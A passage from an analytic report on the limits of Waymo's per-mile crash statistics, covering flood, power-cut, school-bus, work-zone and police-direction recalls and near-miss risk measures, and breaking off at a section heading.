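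In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 41% of Waymo's happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, so Waymo's ratio of dark to light crashes was 1.8 times the human ratio. That is close to the 2024 study's ratio of 1.98 for turns, but here Waymo's total mileage allows a rough estimate of crash rates. If its cars drove the same share of their miles after dark as people did, they crashed about 52% less often than people in the dark and 74% less often in the light. A taxi service probably drives a larger share of its miles in the evening than private cars do, in which case the reduction in the dark was larger than 52%.

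Teoh and colleagues counted dawn and dusk as light, so a problem confined to those short periods could be missed in these figures. The result for turns has held up less well, at least for Waymo. Its latest figures show only a small fraction of the expected number of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where turning is common.

### The San Antonio flood

Waymo began driverless service in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio in February 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). In early April one of its empty cars became stranded in floodwater there. On 20 April another empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

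In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". On faster roads, the software might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The filing gives no cause for this. The designers may have made the software less likely to stop on these roads because stopping in a fast lane can cause a rear-end crash, but this is a guess.

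The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles capable of driverless operation, and Waymo estimated that every one had the defect. The software dated from as far back as March 2022. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) reported the recall and also quoted Waymo's figures over 170 million driverless miles, including the claim that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That claim could be accurate even if every car in the fleet would drive into a flood, because so few of the miles involved one.

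The flood would barely have changed the crash record either. Both San Antonio cars were empty, so neither incident added an injury, and San Antonio is not among the five cities in Waymo's latest comparison.

FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect allows vehicle to* reports two flash flood warnings in the San Antonio area on 20 April, both rated a "considerable" threat. Those warnings and the stranding two weeks earlier were better evidence of whether a Waymo would be safe in San Antonio that night than the 170 million miles.

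### Water after the first fix

The same day, Waymo stopped sending cars to faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. This interim remedy was meant to keep the cars away from floods, not to change how they respond to one. On 11 May, NHTSA (2026) noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended filing.

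Cars entered water again after the interim fix. On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio flood, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour. An empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It stayed there for about an hour until the water went down and a person could drive it away. Waymo said this was the only car it had to recover in Atlanta and that "a handful" of others were held up, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

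At least one car had a passenger, Rachel Knudsen, who told a local television station that her Waymo got past one pool of water but hit a second without slowing as much as she expected, according to The Washington Times (2026). She said the pool was not especially deep. The recalled defect concerned faster roads, so the Atlanta cases may not involve exactly that defect, but they show that the restrictions did not keep Waymo's cars out of water.

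Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars for bad weather. In Atlanta, so much rain fell so quickly that the car was stuck before any alert came out, according to a Waymo explanation quoted by Carscoops. Restrictions based on alerts can't help when the flood comes first, which leaves the car's own response to water as the last safeguard. Waymo was still working on that response in May.

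The company, which had already closed its San Antonio service in late April, then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Soon afterwards, the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also listed Nashville.

On November 18, 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., after its cars had blocked traffic at flooded places in San Francisco, including Oak Street and Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. One car stopped in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. Five days later, Waymo paused service at 4 a.m., after talks with the mayor and before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

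Most of the San Francisco complaints were about cars that stopped and blocked the street, whereas the San Antonio car failed to stop when it should have. Software that treats every large puddle as impassable will keep cars out of creeks but leave them blocking intersections, while software that allows cars through more puddles will sometimes send them into deep water. A drop in flooded cars is therefore an improvement only if blocked streets don't increase to match.

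Pausing service before a storm protects passengers whether or not the software has improved, but it also keeps storm miles out of the record. The more reliably Waymo stays off the road in bad weather, the less its crash rate can show about how its cars would handle an unexpected storm, like the one in Atlanta.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait at the intersection for a reply. In the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo (2025) wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

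Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that the first traffic signals went dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and the answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

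A total of 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some cars must have stopped more than once, so the number of cars that stopped is unknown. Waymo says the total includes stops with causes other than the power cut, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve a car 62 times, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*.

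Waymo at first treated the stoppage figures as confidential. It released these totals three weeks after officials asked for them at a conference described in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city still does not have the location and duration of each stop, which it wants for emergency planning.

San Francisco compiled its own account from emergency calls and staff reports. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency in Response to* (2026), filed with the commission, reports 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another incident delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The first firefighters to reach the substation that had caused the power cut found a Waymo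 blocking traffic there and had to move it to make room for more crews.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents, up from six, and thinks the count is too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. It admits that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but the increase is large enough to take seriously.

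### How the requests piled up

If a power cut doubles the number of requests for remote assistance, the wait can go from almost nothing to many minutes, because a queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. As an invented example, suppose 20 workers each answer one request a minute and together normally receive 15 a minute. If a power cut doubles that to 30, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to join will wait 15 minutes.

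Stalled cars can also create more work for the same staff by blocking other cars, which then need help too. Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was new. It says they worked well in smaller power cuts, but that did not predict how they would work in a larger one with a larger fleet. A five-second wait for confirmation does no harm, but the length of the wait depends on how many other cars are sending requests. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over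 Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called the Waymo hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. This early warning was in the city's call records but would not have appeared in any crash rate or mileage total.

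After the power cut, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can now also mark a whole district as having no power, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Both changes address the cause, but they would have helped less on 4 July 2026, when crowds, traffic and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymos. Some were stuck for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

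### Why a per-mile average misses a common cause

The power cut was a common-cause failure, in which one event makes many vehicles fail together. Human drivers also get stuck at dark signals, and San Francisco's trains had to cut service that day. But human drivers make different decisions at the same intersection and don't wait for remote support, while hundreds of robotaxis running the same software can all end up waiting for the same support staff.

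An annual average would not show that Waymo's 62 retrievals in December 2025 all came during one emergency, when the city most needed clear streets. At Waymo's present pace of about 4 million miles a week, 62 retrievals in a year would come to 0.3 per million miles, whether they were clustered or spread out. If they happened independently, there would be about one every six days, and three on the same day only about once in four years, so a few tow trucks could easily cope.

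Retrievals during a power cut aren't independent, so calculating the chance of 62 in a day from the average, as if they were, gives a probability that is far too small. More miles won't correct this error. Predicting what happens in a large power cut requires data from other large power cuts the fleet has been through. Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by December 2025, but it described the event as a novel challenge, so its relevant sample was close to zero.

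A sample of large power cuts grows slowly. If a fleet got through 10 without trouble, the chance of trouble in the next could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That estimate also assumes the power cuts were comparable, with a similar number of cars on the road each time. San Francisco has asked regulators to require companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to rehearse those plans with the city. Rehearsals seem a better way to discover problems such as an overloaded hotline than waiting for the next power cut.

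### Snow and ice

Waymo opened its driverless service in Denver, a city with snowy winters, in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions in late November, and that its new Ojai taxi is built to do better in adverse conditions. Waymo evidently did not think its mileage elsewhere had shown how well its cars drive in winter. It has published no crash rate for Denver, and a rate from the first weeks would mostly reflect autumn driving.

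One winter may not be enough to produce a useful injury crash rate for snow and ice. Suppose a fleet drives 200,000 miles a week through a 20-week winter, with a tenth of those miles, or 400,000 in total, on snow or ice. If human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles in those conditions, the fleet would need to drive a million such miles, or two and a half winters, without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better. If the human rate were twice as high, the fleet would need a little over one winter.

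If Waymo pauses service during blizzards, as it now does during floods, its winter record will come mainly from light snow and cleared roads. That record could support a prediction about an ordinary January day in Denver, but it would be weak evidence of how a car would perform if heavy snow started earlier than forecast while it was carrying a passenger.

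## School buses, closed lanes and police directions

Drivers encounter school buses and roadworks every day, and both come with temporary rules that override normal driving. A driver must wait for a school bus with its stop arm out even if the road beside it is clear, stay out of lanes closed off by cones, and obey a police officer instead of a traffic light. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed four recalls because its cars had broken rules like these. Only one followed a reported collision, so the violations hardly affected Waymo's crash rate.

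### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The fault that made them pass stopped school buses came later, in a software release dated 20 August, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long been designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August release changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

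The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove past it. Waymo discovered this through its own monitoring. In October its engineers found why cars were passing school buses more often, and they installed corrected software in all 3,067 driverless cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

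An update introduced the fault, so nobody could have predicted it from the fleet's earlier miles, and it did not show up in the crash rate afterwards. At BGR's figure of 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles between mid-September and the start of the fix without a crash caused by the fault. When Waymo announced the recall, it was claiming 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but neither figure depended on whether its cars waited for school buses.

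Disengagement reports would not have helped either. California's reports did not cover Texas or Georgia, where schools recorded the violations, and a driverless car has nobody on board to take over. A safety driver testing the August release might have caught the fault, but only if the car had encountered a school bus loading or unloading children.

### School-bus incidents after the fix

In a November 2025 letter that NHTSA later released, the Austin school district listed 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. At least five of the Austin violations came after Waymo had told the district that it had fixed the software. Some of those five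 or more may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet, because it took until 17 November to reach every car.

Incidents continued after that date. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (an investigation into whether a recall worked) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not published the total or concluded that the fix was inadequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

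The fix may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it. Only eight weeks separated the first known incident from the end of the update. If the later incidents all happened by the end of March 2026, they were spread over about 16 school weeks, and most incidents would fall after the fix even if it had cut the weekly number by nearly half. If they were spread over the whole year, or about 36 school weeks, most incidents would fall after the fix even if it had cut the weekly number by three-quarters.

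This calculation assumes that the cars met school buses equally often throughout, which is unlikely for a growing fleet. A proper comparison would divide the incidents by the number of encounters. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA required Waymo to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Neither Waymo nor the agency has made the answer public.

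The update may also have corrected one fault and left others in place. The recall concerned cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then moved again too soon. NHTSA's investigation is broader and covers any pass of a school bus that is loading or unloading. In the incident that prompted it, a Waymo came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The car may never have begun to stop for the bus, in which case the recalled fault would not explain the pass.

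Remote workers can cause such incidents too. In January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus but drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* on the news aggregator Head Topics. To prevent such mistakes, Waymo would have to change what it asks its remote workers or how much the car relies on their answers, because correcting how the car predicts a bus's movements would not be enough.

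Waymo's claim of no citations since March is better evidence of improvement than the announcement of the fix. Waymo received 12 citations in the seven weeks to 14 November 2025. At that rate it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November 2026, so chance can't explain a total of zero. Less enforcement could explain it, since someone has to record and report a violation before Waymo is cited. If the claim is accurate and enforcement hasn't declined, the cars probably behave better around school buses now. But the improvement seems to have taken several months longer than Waymo first said.

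### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes several double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and other children nearby. The child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to Waymo.

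According to *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. An impact at 6 miles per hour has about an eighth of the energy of one at 17. Waymo also claimed that even an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. This is plausible, since a computer can react faster than a person, but the claim only covers what happened after the child appeared.

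NHTSA is also investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for a street full of children at drop-off time, whether it kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact. Head Topics gives the limit as 25 miles per hour, so the car was probably below it, but a careful driver might have gone even slower.

Waymo's figures suggest that the car would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been travelling slightly slower. Braking with the same force over the same distance always reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount. Here the square fell from 289 (17²) to 36 (6²), a drop of 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car travelling at just under 16 miles per hour would have stopped in time if it had begun to brake at the same distance from the child. The estimate is rough, but it shows why the car's speed before the child appeared matters at least as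 much as its reaction.

The collision did enter Waymo's crash record, as one pedestrian injury. That record is very good overall, but it combines crashes from all streets and times of day. A car that drives too fast outside schools for half an hour each morning could still have a very low pedestrian crash rate.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, and the NTSB is also investigating. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentioned both investigations on 20 November but gave no outcome for either.

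### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The table lists what followed in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a freeway work zone in Phoenix |
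| 19 April | Five more cars do so in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway service after a pause |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The spring dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones separating a closed lane from an open one. Waymo said this happened because the software did not recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

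One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that in May his Waymo drove past construction signs and flashing lights, and that it sped up with police in the distance. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

When Waymo filed the recall in June, it claimed to have driven more than 170 million miles with a 13-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. But its cars had driven 127 million of those miles by the end of September 2025, so about three-quarters of the total came before the public freeway service began. Those miles provided little evidence of how the cars would respond to a closed ramp.

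The recall filing lists no entry into a freeway closure before 11 April, about five months after the freeway service opened, although it mentions unspecified "other events". TNW argues that work zones are a daily feature of American freeways and that a service unable to detect them reliably was not ready. The cars must have handled many closures correctly in those five months, which complicates this argument. Waymo has not said how many closures the cars met, so outsiders can't tell whether the 13 entries represent one failure in 20 encounters or one in 20,000.

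If a robotaxi entered a closed lane without crashing, only disengagement records could have captured it, since a safety driver would probably take over on seeing the cones. But Waymo left out takeovers that its simulations showed to be unnecessary, and a simulated car might drive through an empty closed lane without hitting anything, so disengagement records could have missed the problem too. California's new rule may not help either, because misreading a row of cones may not count as a malfunction or degradation.

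### Why the freeway fixes did not hold

Waymo's cars twice entered work zones after the company had taken steps to prevent it. After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, the seven Bay Area cars entered closed lanes by driving between cones rather than past a closed ramp. A measure designed around the Phoenix failures could have worked as intended in Phoenix without preventing the Bay Area entries.

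The June remedy was broader. Waymo improved the software's recognition of work zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down if they might be in one. It also made remote assistance more available to cars that had entered a zone and took steps to keep cars out of planned closures. It began installing the software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

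The earliest incidents in published accounts of the next recall occurred on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway service resumed. A gap that long could easily have occurred even if the fix did nothing. The spring entries happened on only three dates in about six months of service. At that rate, the chance of 14 weeks without an entry is about one in five. This estimate counts each date as one event, because cars that drive into the same closure on the same day are not independent.

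It is also unclear how much the remedy helped. The cars made 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and by autumn it served more cities, so the rate per freeway mile may well have fallen. Calculating that rate would require freeway mileage for both periods.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the November filing, which covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The count of 11 comes from this filing. The date of the best-known incident, in which three cars entered a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, is somewhat uncertain. A DMV spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, dated it to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.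 The recall accounts list three entries on 9 November. These may be the same three cars, though this is an assumption.

The DMV's date is better evidence of when the Burlingame cars entered, because the recall accounts don't place the 9 November entries there. If that date is right, the Burlingame entries were among the eight up to 6 November, and three more cars drove into a closed lane on 9 November. But both dates involve three cars, so they may refer to the same entries, and one of the dates may be wrong. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three Burlingame cars entered on separate occasions, which makes the dates less clear.

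### California's freeway ban

The California DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits on 11 November, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It had decided that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into active work zones with workers and equipment present. The department was evidently also reacting to the failure of earlier fixes, since it said that the latest incident had come "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (WOKV, 2026).

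Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too. It can still test on California's freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continues. To get the restriction lifted, it must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

The condition for lifting the ban had still not been met on 30 November, when Rivers reported that Waymo was working on a final remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. As with the flood recall, the interim measure prevents new incidents but provides no evidence that the software has improved.

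### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo's other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-news site AutoSpies, describes the 8 May 2026 crash that led to the recall. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

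An officer's order to stop applies until the officer changes it, even if a passing truck blocks the car's view. A human driver easily remembers the order, but the Waymo seems to have treated it as applying only while the officer was visible.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces what is probably Waymo's federal report of the same crash. The public version omits the exact day but describes a collision in Austin that May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. According to the report, the Waymo stopped, "proceeded into the intersection" after cross traffic cleared, and slowed for a car that an officer had directed to enter. The Waymo was moving at 8 miles per hour. Nobody reported an injury and no airbag deployed, but both cars needed a tow.

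The crash report leaves out that an officer had signalled the Waymo to stop and that the car had lost sight of the officer. A researcher reading it would find a minor collision at a confusing intersection and have little reason to suspect a fault in every Waymo on the road. If the two accounts describe the same crash, it was in the federal record from May, but the public could not learn its cause until November. The crash also did not count toward Waymo's totals of injury and airbag crashes.

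Waymo had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and the fault was still present, or at least possible. Those miles provided little evidence about the fault because so few of them involved an officer directing traffic, and even fewer involved an officer who briefly disappeared from view. The report also lists the car as within its operational design domain, so by Waymo's own definition the car should have been able to handle the situation.

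Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It is too early to tell whether the fix has worked. If cars with the old software disobeyed an officer once in every 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the new software does better. Waymo can't show this from a few weeks without another crash unless it also counts the encounters.

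On the day the update was complete, another Waymo failed to follow police directions on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Highway patrol officers were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol vehicles drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normal on a freeway, but during a traffic break everyone must stay behind the patrol cars, even if the road ahead is empty.

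Waymo had designed the new fix for officers at intersections. The June software also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a work zone. The traffic break happened outside both settings, so it does not show that the new fix failed.

### How Waymo and the regulator can both be right

Waymo says that none of the 11 recent closed-lane entries caused a collision or an injury, and that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It called the November recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety. The California DMV, however, considered the same cars an imminent hazard on freeways. Both can be true because Waymo's crash rate averages all its driving, while the DMV was concerned with what happens once a car enters a work zone.

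If each entry into a closed lane had a 5% chance of injuring someone, the 24 known entries in roughly a year of freeway service would cause an average of 1.2 injury crashes. At 4 million miles a week and its usual crash rate, Waymo's fleet would have about 139 injury crashes a year, so these entries would add less than 1%. Waymo could still truthfully report about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but few regulators would let a company repeatedly expose road workers to a 5% chance of injury.

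The true chance of a collision per entry may be much lower than 5%, but 11 entries without a collision are too few to show it. Even if the entries were independent, the chance could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The three cars on 9 November may all have entered the same closure, which would weaken the evidence further. Waymo's claim that nobody was hurt is relevant but does not establish that such entries are safe.

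The ban could also do some harm. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, passengers who switch to human-driven cars will face more risk, and so will the people around them. This objection would be stronger if Waymo published a crash rate for freeways alone and compared it with a human benchmark for the same roads. A fair comparison would also include how often human drivers enter work zones by mistake. Until such figures exist, evidence from ordinary streets can't settle whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes.

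The DMV's restriction is narrow enough to be consistent with Waymo's good record. It stopped only driverless freeway trips, where failures kept recurring. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where its low injury rate is best established. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports the ban alongside a falling crash rate per million miles. More miles on open freeways could lower that rate further but would not satisfy the DMV, which requires evidence of how the cars respond when a lane is closed or an officer is directing traffic.

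## Simulation, near-miss measures and safety cases as alternatives

To get California's freeway ban lifted, Waymo will need evidence other than more miles on open freeways, such as staged tests or simulation. These methods are attractive for unfamiliar conditions because nobody has to wait for a crash. But simulator forecasts need to be checked against later events as much as forecasts based on crash rates do.

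### California's new measures

Companies that test in California must now report four things, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines:

- **System failures:** malfunctions or degradations that prevent the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company reports each one that made a safety driver take over, with the time, place and cause.
- **Immobilisations:** stops in an active traffic lane after which a driverless car cannot continue, so that someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
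- **Hard braking:** slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It counts only where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher.
- **Mileage:** the miles each car drove in automated mode, separately for supervised and driverless testing.

Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. This measure is the most likely to record a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, if an officer sees it.

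The duty to report the four measures began 120 days after the rules took effect, in late August 2026 at the earliest, so nobody could yet have compared a useful series of these reports with later crashes.

Suppose a cyclist wobbles and the safety driver brakes as a precaution. The table shows how this takeover would count under the old and new rules, with a sensor fault for comparison.

| Takeover | Old disengagement rule | New system-failure rule |
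|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes for the cyclist, and a simulation shows the car would have slowed in time | Reportable on the DMV's reading, but Waymo left such events out | Not reported |
| Driver brakes for the cyclist, and a simulation shows a collision | Reported | Reported only if the misjudgement counts as a malfunction or degradation |
| Driver takes over because a sensor has failed | Reported as a failure of the technology | Reported, whatever a simulation predicts |

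The new rule stops companies from leaving out a system failure on the ground that the car came to no harm in simulation, but it may create a new gap in reporting. Software that misjudges a cyclist while working as designed has not obviously malfunctioned, and the company is the first to judge whether it has. A takeover that prevented a collision could therefore go unreported, even though such takeovers reveal the most about how the car would drive alone.

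The definition of an immobilisation is narrow too. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, nearly all of the long stops by Waymo's cars ended with the car driving on by itself, so only the few dozen that ended in a retrieval would count under the new definition. A car could delay an ambulance for half an hour and not be reported as immobilised if it eventually drove off. The reports are useful for spotting common-cause failures, because companies must state whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another.

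The California DMV chose a hard-braking threshold that would exclude harmless and even sensible manoeuvres. It limited the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. The measure is therefore suited to detecting cars that brake for no reason and get hit from behind, but it would miss a car that brakes hard for a child on a 25 mph street.

A low count of hard-braking events can also be a bad sign. Uber had deliberately restricted hard braking, so its car slowed by only about 5 miles per hour before it killed Elaine Herzberg, too little to count as hard braking under California's definition.

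### From close calls to crashes

Each hard-braking report must give the distance to the object and the closing speed when the braking began. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time to collision, a common near-miss measure. For example, a car closing at 10 metres per second on an object 20 metres away has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Researchers usually call an encounter a near miss if the time to collision falls below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds.

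Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a fleet collects data on them quickly. But *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of near-miss measures, points out that a count of them is not enough to tell how likely a crash is. For example, one fleet might have many mild close calls while another has a few that came within a fraction of a second of a crash.

Analysts can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics concerned with rare events, to estimate crash frequency from near misses. They fit a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extend it to the point where the time to collision reaches zero, which is a crash. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this method to simulated traffic at intersections. It reverses the sign of the time to collision so that higher values mean more danger. If *G*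 is the fitted distribution, the risk of a crash in the observation period is *R* = 1 − *G*(0). Analysts multiply this risk by the number of such periods in a year to forecast annual crashes.

For near misses below a threshold of *c* seconds, the standard formula is

*R* = (1 + *ξc*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

*σ* describes how far near misses typically fall below the threshold, and *ξ* describes how quickly the worst ones become rare. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*c*/*σ*). The next table shows how much the formula's result depends on *ξ* for an invented fleet with 10,000 near misses, a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a *σ* of 0.15 seconds.

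| *ξ* | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | None | None |

A small change in *ξ* can turn a forecast of 10 crashes into a forecast that crashes are impossible. With only 100 near misses to fit, the 95% margin of error on *ξ* is about ±0.2, which is wider than the full range of *ξ* values in the table. Ten thousand near misses would reduce it to about ±0.02, so the method is much more reliable for large fleets than for small ones.

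*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied extreme value theory to data from the sensors on Waymo's cars. For each pair of vehicles on a conflicting course, it took the lowest time to collision as one data point and let the risk vary with the vehicles' movements, such as their steering angles. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, research of this kind has estimated short-term crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These estimates describe the danger on particular roads, not the crash rate of Waymo's own fleet. No published study appears to have confirmed them against the fleet's later crashes.

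Extreme value theory doesn't need crash records. This makes it useful for a new fleet, but it also lets an analyst produce a precise forecast without ever finding out whether it was right. Older methods fit a regression between near misses and recorded crashes, so they use real crash data from the start.

The method also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. That is reasonable for late braking behind another car, but many of the failures in Waymo's recalls had no such build-up, because they involved hazards such as flooded roads or empty lanes behind cones rather than another vehicle on a collision course. If a company calculates near misses from what its cars detect, it will miss any that involve an object the car never detected. Extrapolating to a year assumes that the rest of the year resembles the period observed, so a forecast from dry weeks can't account for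 snow.

### Tests of chosen scenarios

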